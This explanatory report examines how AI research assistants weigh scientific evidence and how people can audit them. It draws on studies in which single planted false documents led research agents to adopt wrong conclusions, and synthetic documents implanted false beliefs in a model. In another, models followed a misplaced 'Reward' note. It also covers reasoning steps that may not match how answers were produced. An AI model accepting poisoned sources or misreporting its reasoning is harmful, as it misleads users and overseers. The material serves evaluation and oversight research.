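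The classifier was also less consistent than its score suggests. Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one, which together should have moved belief by the sum of their separate effects. The classifier missed that sum by 4.2 decibans on average, compared with less than 1 for the other two versions of Ibis0 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave a strong result about 1 deciban more weight when that result came first. Rewarding a model only for its final probabilities can therefore produce good forecasts without teaching it to weigh evidence consistently.

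A calibrated model could also help choose which study to look for next. Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to calculate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most, and the first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the choice of any model they simply asked to pick. But Ibis0 also measured the information gained, which favours its own choices. The method was only slightly better than asking Opus 5 when measured by belief in the correct conclusion.

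### What carried over to a new area

Igoe and colleagues then trained classifiers on two areas and tested each on the third. Depending on the test area, the classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration that comes from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. The Brier scores were 0.254 for drugs, 0.234 for cancer genes and 0.299 for genetic variants. Only the cancer gene score was better than the 0.25 that results from always predicting 50%.

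Even the calibration result may not generalise. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that, because half of the hypotheses in every area were true, a classifier could have learned to centre its forecasts on 50% in one area and done the same in others. Such forecasts would be too high on average in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true. A stricter test would vary the share of true hypotheses between areas and check whether the model adjusts.

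Some of the skill within each area also came from sources other than weighing evidence. The classifier did best on genetic variants, but there it assigned the correct conclusion an average probability of 73% before it was given any results, and 16 results added only 5 percentage points. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so the training data contained near-copies of some test questions. On cancer genes, the classifier started near 50% and gained 18 points from the results, which is better evidence that it learned to use them. On the drug hypotheses, a simple program given only the numbers, without the names of drugs, genes or cells, scored 0.221, close to the classifier's 0.206 (lower is better).

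The evidence in EDB-Bio is also much tidier than a set of papers. Each item is a standardised summary, such as an effect with its standard error and P value, and comes with a label like "same drug as target, different cell line". The model has to judge how well a result in one setting predicts a result in another, which resembles GRADE's indirectness. It doesn't have to detect that patients dropped out, that an assessor knew who had received the drug, or that an abstract reports the wrong outcome. Igoe and colleagues suggest extending the approach to details of methods and conflicts of interest. Since ranking skill didn't carry over from one area of biology to another, a developer would probably need training examples with those flaws.

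### What should count as the right answer?

Each hypothesis in EDB-Bio has its own hidden experiment, which serves as an answer key. Developers would have to choose a substitute for clinical questions, which have no such key, and each option would teach the model something different.

Reviewers' conclusions are the easiest training answers to collect. Cochrane has published thousands of reviews, many with ratings for individual trials. A model trained on them could learn to separate "no difference" from "uncertain effect", and to lower its confidence when most of the evidence is flawed. But a proper scoring rule calibrates a model to the answers it is trained on. If 60% of review teams would rate a body of evidence "low", the best forecast is a 60% chance of a "low" rating, which describes reviewers rather than the treatment. The model would also learn reviewers' habits, such as writing "no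 difference" when a wide confidence interval leaves the question open.

**Later large trials** are closer to the truth. A developer could show the model only the studies available in, say, 2015 and ask it to predict the result of a large trial that reported in 2020. With enough such cases, the model could learn how often large trials confirm promising results from small or unblinded ones, which reviewers have never been able to measure well. The nearest example comes from forecasting. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to predict real events, with the negative Brier score as its reward once the outcome was known.

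A trial's headline result is still an imperfect training target. If a treatment has a 50% chance of working and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, the chance that the trial finds a significant benefit is about 41% (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.025, where 0.025 is the chance of a false positive in that direction). A model that learned to predict significance would therefore underestimate the chance that the treatment works. It would be better to train the model to predict the size of the effect, and to score the prediction against the trial's estimate, allowing for that estimate's uncertainty.

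Researchers also choose which treatments to test in large trials, often picking those with promising early evidence or those experts disagree about. A model trained on those cases may be wrong about treatments that nobody thought worth testing. The model may also remember a trial's results instead of weighing the evidence, if the results were reported before its training data ended.

Training on replication results would teach a model to recognise findings that don't hold up. Experts predicted the results well in the replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, so the original papers must contain some signs of whether a finding will replicate. But suitable replications are scarce, including for clinical studies. A replication can also fail because it was too small or had different participants, or succeed because it repeats the original study's flaw. If two unblinded trials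 both exaggerate a benefit, a model trained to predict whether they agree would learn to trust the exaggeration.

These weaknesses differ enough that developers could use one target to check another. They could train a model on reviewers' ratings and then test whether it predicts the results of later trials better than those ratings do. A model that only copied the reviewers' habits should do no better.

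### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

A model trained with a perfect answer key may still not learn to weigh evidence, because it can often find the answer another way. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) criticizes training search agents only on correct answers, because the reward is the same whether an agent resolved a conflict carefully or ignored it. It proposes a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. This reward model also considers whether the sources are independent and whether the answer identifies conflicts and settles them by the sources' authority and date.

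An experiment in *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem. The researchers gave small models maths and coding questions along with answers from two other AI agents. Over five earlier rounds, one agent had always been right and the other always wrong. After training the models with a reward for correct answers, they swapped the agents' roles, so that the one with the perfect record now gave the wrong answer. When the agents showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by only about five percentage points or less, whereas a model that relied on track records should have failed badly.

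It may have been reasonable for the models to rely on the agents' reasoning instead of their records, since good reasoning can be better evidence. But when both agents were wrong, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 20% and 49%, so the models weren't checking the reasoning very well.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model is given only the earlier rounds, describes each agent's reliability, and receives a separate reward for naming the better agent. In the second, it is given that description with the new question and the agents' answers. Withholding the question until the second stage stops the model from skipping the history. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model beat one about eight times its size that had no access to the history.

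GRADE follows a similar order, but the first-stage reward depends on knowing which source is reliable. Zhou and colleagues knew because they had built the agents to be reliable or unreliable. For clinical trials, developers could reward facts that people can verify, such as whether the assessor was blinded, but not the amount of bias that resulted. They can also train against one known error at a time, as *Whose Facts Win?* did by fine-tuning against the effect of repeated tables.

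### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Current models give little weight to a source's reliability unless a prompt tells them how to use it, as the weighting principle in the previous section did. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models numerical questions, then told them that a named news outlet had given a particular answer. Reliable outlets changed the models' answers only slightly more than unreliable ones did. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sources.

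Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't always help. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a predictor with 25% accuracy had chosen a certain option. That is chance level with four options, so the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1. Both models still moved towards the predicted option. They did so even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that option out.

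Training might teach a model to weigh evidence in a calibrated way, and Ashkinaze and colleagues have released about 280,000 questions that developers could use. In their experiment, the accuracy of a claim did not depend on the outlet it came from, so the researchers could measure the influence of each separately. If a developer copied that design for training and rewarded correct answers, the model would learn to ignore the outlet's name, because the name would not help it find the correct answer. To teach the model to use the name, the developer would have to make reliable outlets right more often. About 96% of the questions are about World Bank statistics, so a model trained on them might learn little about other kinds of claim.

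A model may also pick up a source's reliability from ordinary training text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) first clearly demonstrated this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced famous people's names with made-up aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias was. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which acted as its source. Statements from one source always matched the facts in the rest of the training data, while statements from the other never did.

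In a second stage, the model saw statements about new aliases, with nothing to show which were true. It learned more from the source that had been reliable before, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this as the model inferring that the source is reliable, because that hypothesis best explains the earlier data.

The effect was small, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not fully explain it. It grew with the size of the model and with how consistently the source predicted the truth. On one test, however, the model learned more from a source it had never seen than from one that had proved reliable. When the sources were 95% consistent, the model relied more on the source than on whether a statement agreed with the other facts. A reader who did that would keep believing a trusted journal's rare mistakes after seeing better evidence.

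A later experiment with more realistic documents found no such effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. The model adopted the claims to the same extent whether the documents attributed them to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none. How directly and consistently the documents stated the claim mattered much more.

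The two findings are compatible. In the 2023 experiment, the model could learn which source to trust because one was right and the other wrong. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so the model could not learn from them that one institution was more reliable than another. Their result still suggests that a respected name adds little by itself, and that many consistent documents can implant a false claim without one.

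### Labels in the training text

*The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers usually train models on mixed documents without source information, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by their style. This makes it harder for the model to learn each source's track record, and it could trust an advertisement written like a journal article as much as an actual article.

Developers can add the missing information by putting each document's web address before its text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that this made training more efficient, and that adding an address to a prompt could later steer the model's answers. Experiments with scrambled addresses suggested that the addresses worked mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model would need that grouping to learn a source's track record, but the addresses alone don't show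 which sites are accurate.

In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also make a model worse at inferring hidden properties from a short text. A model that learned to rely on source labels might therefore be worse at judging a document without one.

If a label is too reliable in training, the model may stop considering anything else. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" had the same effect. Without any notes, the models still got 72% to 78% of the questions right on average, so an ordinary test would have missed the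 problem. Telling two of the models to ignore the notes didn't help.

The same thing could happen if developers trained a model on studies with perfect risk-of-bias labels. The model might learn to follow the label without reading the methods, and then trust any flawed study labelled "low risk". Less reliable labels may reduce this danger. In another of Jia and Wu's experiments, the model followed a misplaced note 95% of the time when the notes had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time when they had been right half the time. Developers can check for the problem by moving a label from one study to another without changing either paper. If the methods sections clearly show which study is flawed, the model's conclusion should barely change.

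## How can people check the way an AI research assistant weighed its evidence?

A reader who hasn't read the studies can't easily tell whether a fluent synthesis is sound. The model's answer to the CPR question cited three real trials and gave a coherent reason, so checking the citations would not have exposed the mistake. The problem is harder with deep-research tools, which run many searches, read what they find and write a long report. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the main challenge for these tools is reconciling their sources. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists their failures, including skipping source checks and adding redundant text that makes a report look thorough.

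### What one false document can do

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents on 100 invented tasks. In one, the agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names that supplier, so the agent has to combine certificate and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. In a second version of each task, the researchers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer directly.

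| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

The false document made GPT-5.4 stop searching sooner. It ran 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and collected a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. But it could usually weigh the evidence when the researchers gave it all the records at once, answering 91 of the 100 questions correctly even with the false document included.

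An agent that has seen only some of the records can reasonably believe the false document, because those records may not contradict it, but it is a mistake to stop without checking the rest. The test is also harder than most real searches, where some page usually states the right answer. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4's score with the false document rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. A general instruction to verify evidence raised it only to 28.

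Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in long reports. They ran two open-source research agents, each with three different models, on 100 research tasks. For each task, they had a model write documents supporting a false conclusion. On average, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion after the agents received one such document, and none did without one. Giving the agents more documents raised that share only a little. Timing had a larger effect, with 40.5% of reports adopting the conclusion when the documents arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final write-up. Documents that looked like scientific papers persuaded the agents more often than those that looked like social media posts (61% against 37.5%).

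Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply these documents through its interface for local files, and a tool may reasonably give more weight to a user's own files than to a web page.

All three models behind the open-source agents had correctly classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked to verify them. The same gap between recognising a flaw and acting on it appeared with impossible statistics. It also limits what a reader can learn by following citations, because the false document does contain the claim, exactly as the report gives it.

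### Asking a second model

A second model can check a report far faster than a person can, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when models judge which of two answers is better. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they calculate

**equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

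GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each matched the answer key 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Three such judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. With that correlation and 92% accuracy, when one judge is wrong, a given second judge is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Errors were far less correlated between leading models and small open-weight ones (0.07), but the small models were also much less accurate. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, yet a majority vote of all 11 was right slightly less often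 than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and each judge is actually right 96% of the time, with independent errors. The judges would appear to fail together on the mislabelled items. They would score about 92%, and their errors would show a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels and saw little effect, but their judges were right only about 63% of the time, and a few bad labels matter much less at that accuracy.

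*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated grader, though disagreement among the human raters may have contributed to the correlation.

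A second agent can also miss a false conclusion if it relies on the same bad evidence. Zhu and colleagues had another agent, running the same model, check each finished report claim by claim. This lowered the share of reports with a false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The checking agent searched the same pool of documents, so it could find the false document again and accept it.

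### Steps that a person can check

A person can check the steps that led to the assistant's conclusion instead of the conclusion itself. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at Ought, the non-profit research lab where the research assistant Elicit began, broke questions about scientific papers into smaller ones and recorded the model's answer to each. When the final answer was wrong, a developer could use the record to find the step that had failed and improve it. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo used in a trial, and from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had adhered to the treatment.

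Appraisal tools now use the same structure. Kurate links extracted facts to passages, and GRADErater applies explicit rules. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree. The agent's developers still want people to check its output before using it in medicine, law or finance.

For the IRIS question, an assistant could list the number of cases in each trial, who diagnosed them, whether those people knew which treatment the patient had received, and how these facts affected the certainty rating. A reader could check the first three against the papers in a few minutes. The effect on the rating is a judgement, but the reader would at least know that one was needed.

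Checking every step can take nearly as long as doing the appraisal. Ten trials with six ratings each produce 60 ratings. If six are wrong, a random check of 20 has about a 92% chance of finding at least one error, but will probably miss most of them. Checking the ratings that could change the conclusion is often better. In the azithromycin review, for example, the risk-of-bias ratings are the best place to start, because flawed trials carried 85% of the weight.

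The larger weakness is that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Models are poor at reporting which documents influenced them, and they can list sensible appraisals and then give a conclusion that ignores those appraisals. Developers can reduce this problem by calculating the conclusion from the steps under a fixed rule, as GRADE software does. A reader can then change a rating and see how much the result changes. A fixed rule still can't reveal a missing step, such as the appraisal of a trial the search never found.

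### Sharing the ratings with a person

Systematic reviewers usually have two people rate each study independently and then settle their disagreements. A model could replace one of them, leaving a second person to rate only the items on which the first person and the model disagree. Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, tested this with five models from 2023 and 2024. They used three existing sets of ratings:

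- PRISMA, which covers how completely a systematic review reports its methods;
- AMSTAR, which covers how rigorous those methods were;
- PRECIS-2, which covers how closely a trial resembles ordinary care.

The correct answer was the rating two people had agreed on. For each tool, the table shows the model with the highest accuracy in the range Woelfle and colleagues highlight.

| | PRISMA | AMSTAR | PRECIS-2 |
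|---|---|---|---|
| First person alone | 89% | 89% | 75% |
| Best model alone | 70% | 74% | 55% |
| Accuracy where person and model agreed | 96% | 95% | 86% |
| Ratings sent to a second person | 35% | 30% | 71% |

A model much less accurate than a person could still be useful for checking that person's ratings. On PRISMA, the first human rater got 338 of 3,024 ratings wrong. Claude 2's ratings differed from 251 of those and from 803 of the 2,686 correct ones, so a disagreement was about 2.5 times as likely when the human rater was wrong (74%) as when the rater was right (30%). A disagreement is only modest evidence of an error, but it is enough to help choose which ratings to recheck.

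The remaining 87 errors are the dangerous ones because the person and the model agreed, so nobody else would check them. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but those may be harder to catch if people make them too. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because the first person helped decide the correct answers.

The PRECIS-2 gain is less impressive than it looks, because the best result came from GPT-3.5, whose own ratings agreed with the consensus barely more than chance (kappa 0.04). Most of the trials resembled ordinary care, and Woelfle and colleagues suspect that the weaker models were biased towards rating trials that way. If so, agreement with such a model would mostly pick out the common, easy cases.

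Using several models without a person worked less well. Woelfle and colleagues combined nine sets of ratings from the five models. All nine sets agreed on only 26% of the PRISMA ratings and 16% of the AMSTAR ratings. When they agreed, accuracy was 88% on PRISMA and 89% on AMSTAR, about the same as one person's.

Disagreements between people and language models can also show that a checklist question is badly written. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, had five language models apply a checklist for studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. One item asked whether a paper reported the size of each group for every statistical model tried. The language models often answered "yes" after finding the sizes for one statistical model, while people answered "no" unless the paper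 gave them for all. The researchers split this item in two, made others more specific and removed several.

On the same set of studies, GPT-5 mini's kappa with the human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.73. Part of the gain must come from removing difficult items, which makes agreement easier without improving anyone's appraisal. The checklist also covers what a paper reports rather than whether its result is biased. Still, the exercise suggests that another person should look at a study when a person and a model disagree about it, and that someone should rewrite any item they disagree about in study after study.

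### Does the answer move when it should?

People can also test an assistant by changing the evidence it is given and seeing how its answer changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only how a given change should affect the conclusion. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out a simple version of this test, in which a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them.

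A fuller test uses two invented trials of a drug, each with 2,000 patients and hospital admissions as the outcome. The North trial is blinded and has a risk ratio of 0.95 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.20). The South trial is unblinded, its doctors decide whom to admit, and its risk ratio is 0.60 (0.47 to 0.76). The tester gives the assistant both reports and asks for its best estimate of the drug's true effect, then repeats the question with one change at a time.

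Under the Core GRADE rule, reviewers would use only the North trial, because it carries half the weight and the two results clearly differ. The last column shows the estimate of a reader who gives every report equal weight, regardless of quality.

| What the assistant receives | Reviewers' rule | Counting reports equally |
|---|---|---|
| Both trials | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Both, with one hospital's name changed | 0.95 | 0.75 |
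| Both, plus a news story about South's result | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Both, plus a new blinded trial that finds 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both, with the descriptions of blinding swapped | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both, with South's interval changed to 0.59–0.61 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Changing the hospital name shows how much the answer varies for no reason. Adding the new trial catches an assistant that never changes its answer, which would pass the news-story test. Under the reviewers' rule, the new trial also means that South is included in the calculation again, because it no longer differs clearly from the blinded evidence. The interval in the last row is impossibly narrow for 2,000 patients. Even if every patient in the comparison group went to hospital, the narrowest possible interval would be about 0.57 to 0.63.

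Suppose the assistant answers each version 20 times, and its average estimates are 0.80 for the original, 0.80 with the changed name, 0.74 with the news story, 0.73 with the new trial, 0.72 after the swap and 0.76 with the impossible interval. The tester can score the swap as

**share of the correct shift = ln(0.72 ÷ 0.80) ÷ ln(0.60 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 23%**

The assistant therefore gives blinding some weight, but less than a quarter of what the rule requires. The news story moved its estimate almost as far as a new trial did, so the assistant barely distinguishes a copy from independent evidence. If single answers typically vary by about 10%, the difference between two averages of 20 answers has a standard error of about 3%. The 7.5% drop after the news story is therefore probably real, but the 5% drop after the impossible interval could be chance, and the tester would need more runs to find out.

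A real audit should use many sets of trials, vary which result is favourable and shuffle the order of the documents. The tester should ask for estimates or probabilities rather than a choice between two options. The tester also needs to control what the assistant reads, which is easy with uploaded files but difficult with a tool that searches the live web. Zhu and colleagues put their false documents in isolated search pools to avoid contaminating the public web.

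Such tests detect only the errors that someone thought to test for, and a developer who trained a model on the published tests could fix only those errors. They also measure an assistant's general habits, so a good score doesn't show that a particular answer is right. To check an important answer, a reader can remove each source in turn and ask again, much as reviewers do in a sensitivity analysis. This shows whether the conclusion depends on a single document, which the reader can then read.

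### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the theory that exposing a false argument is easier than finding the truth unaided. In the CPR case, one model could argue for "no difference" because no trial was significant. Its opponent could reply that all three trials favoured continuous compressions and that the pooled interval ruled out "no difference". The judge would then need to understand only one point about statistics.

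Some experiments support the use of debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges were right 60% of the time without a debate and 88% after one. For model judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that software checked against the story, a method that suits questions whose answer is in the text. Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of question in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the debaters and judge had the same information.

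*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to weighing evidence. People judged disputed factual claims about covid-19 after either a debate between two models or a conversation with one. Their accuracy was about 10% higher after the debate than after the conversation, but the improvement was smaller among people who began with sceptical views about covid-19.

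Debate is least useful when the dispute is about how much a flaw matters. Both debaters can truthfully quote that the doctors in the IRIS trials knew who had received early treatment, but neither can quote a passage that gives the number of extra diagnoses this caused. Trained reviewers disagree about such questions too. A judge may then favour whichever side sounds more scientific, as the research agents did with documents that looked like papers. Debate also can't expose a flaw that neither model notices, and Hossain's results suggest that two leading models will often miss the same flaw.

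### What review organisations require

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce systematic reviews, have agreed a common policy on AI (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025, *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*). Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI's work.

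Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings. They should report the tool's name, version and date of use, what they used it for, why they consider it sound, its limitations and any financial interest they have in it. They should also describe how they checked the outputs and, where practical, publish the prompts and outputs. An outsider could then repeat some of the checks.

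The policy builds on a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Cochrane reproduces the five categories that RAISE introduced in 2026 for uses of AI:

| Category | What it means for the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | They may use the output directly if they account for its limitations |
| Human verification required | A person must check the output, typically all of it |
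| Requires validation within the review | They must test the tool on their own review and find it good enough |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | They may use it for ideas or as an extra, but not to replace an established method |
| Not acceptable for use | They should not rely on it |

Search agents such as Elicit and Undermind are acceptable for getting a sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, classify AI quality assessment as requiring validation within the review. They distinguish validation, which tests whether a tool performs well on the review in question, from verification, which checks whether particular outputs are correct. Cochrane expects authors who validate a tool to disclose fully how they did so.

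RAISE doesn't specify how accurate a tool has to be, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold. Even with a threshold, a small validation might not show whether a tool meets it. If a model matches the reviewers on 45 of 50 ratings, its agreement is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%.

Gartlehner's *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* describes Cochrane's plan to get better evidence by testing AI tools against traditional methods in about 15 review updates. Cochrane chose the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and aimed to have results in the latter part of 2026. In January 2026, Guyatt wrote that no AI tool for evidence synthesis was yet trustworthy, affordable and easy enough to use for widespread adoption.

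These rules apply to people who publish systematic reviews. Someone who asks a deep-research tool about a treatment gets no such declaration, and usually has no second rater and no set of known answers to test the tool on.
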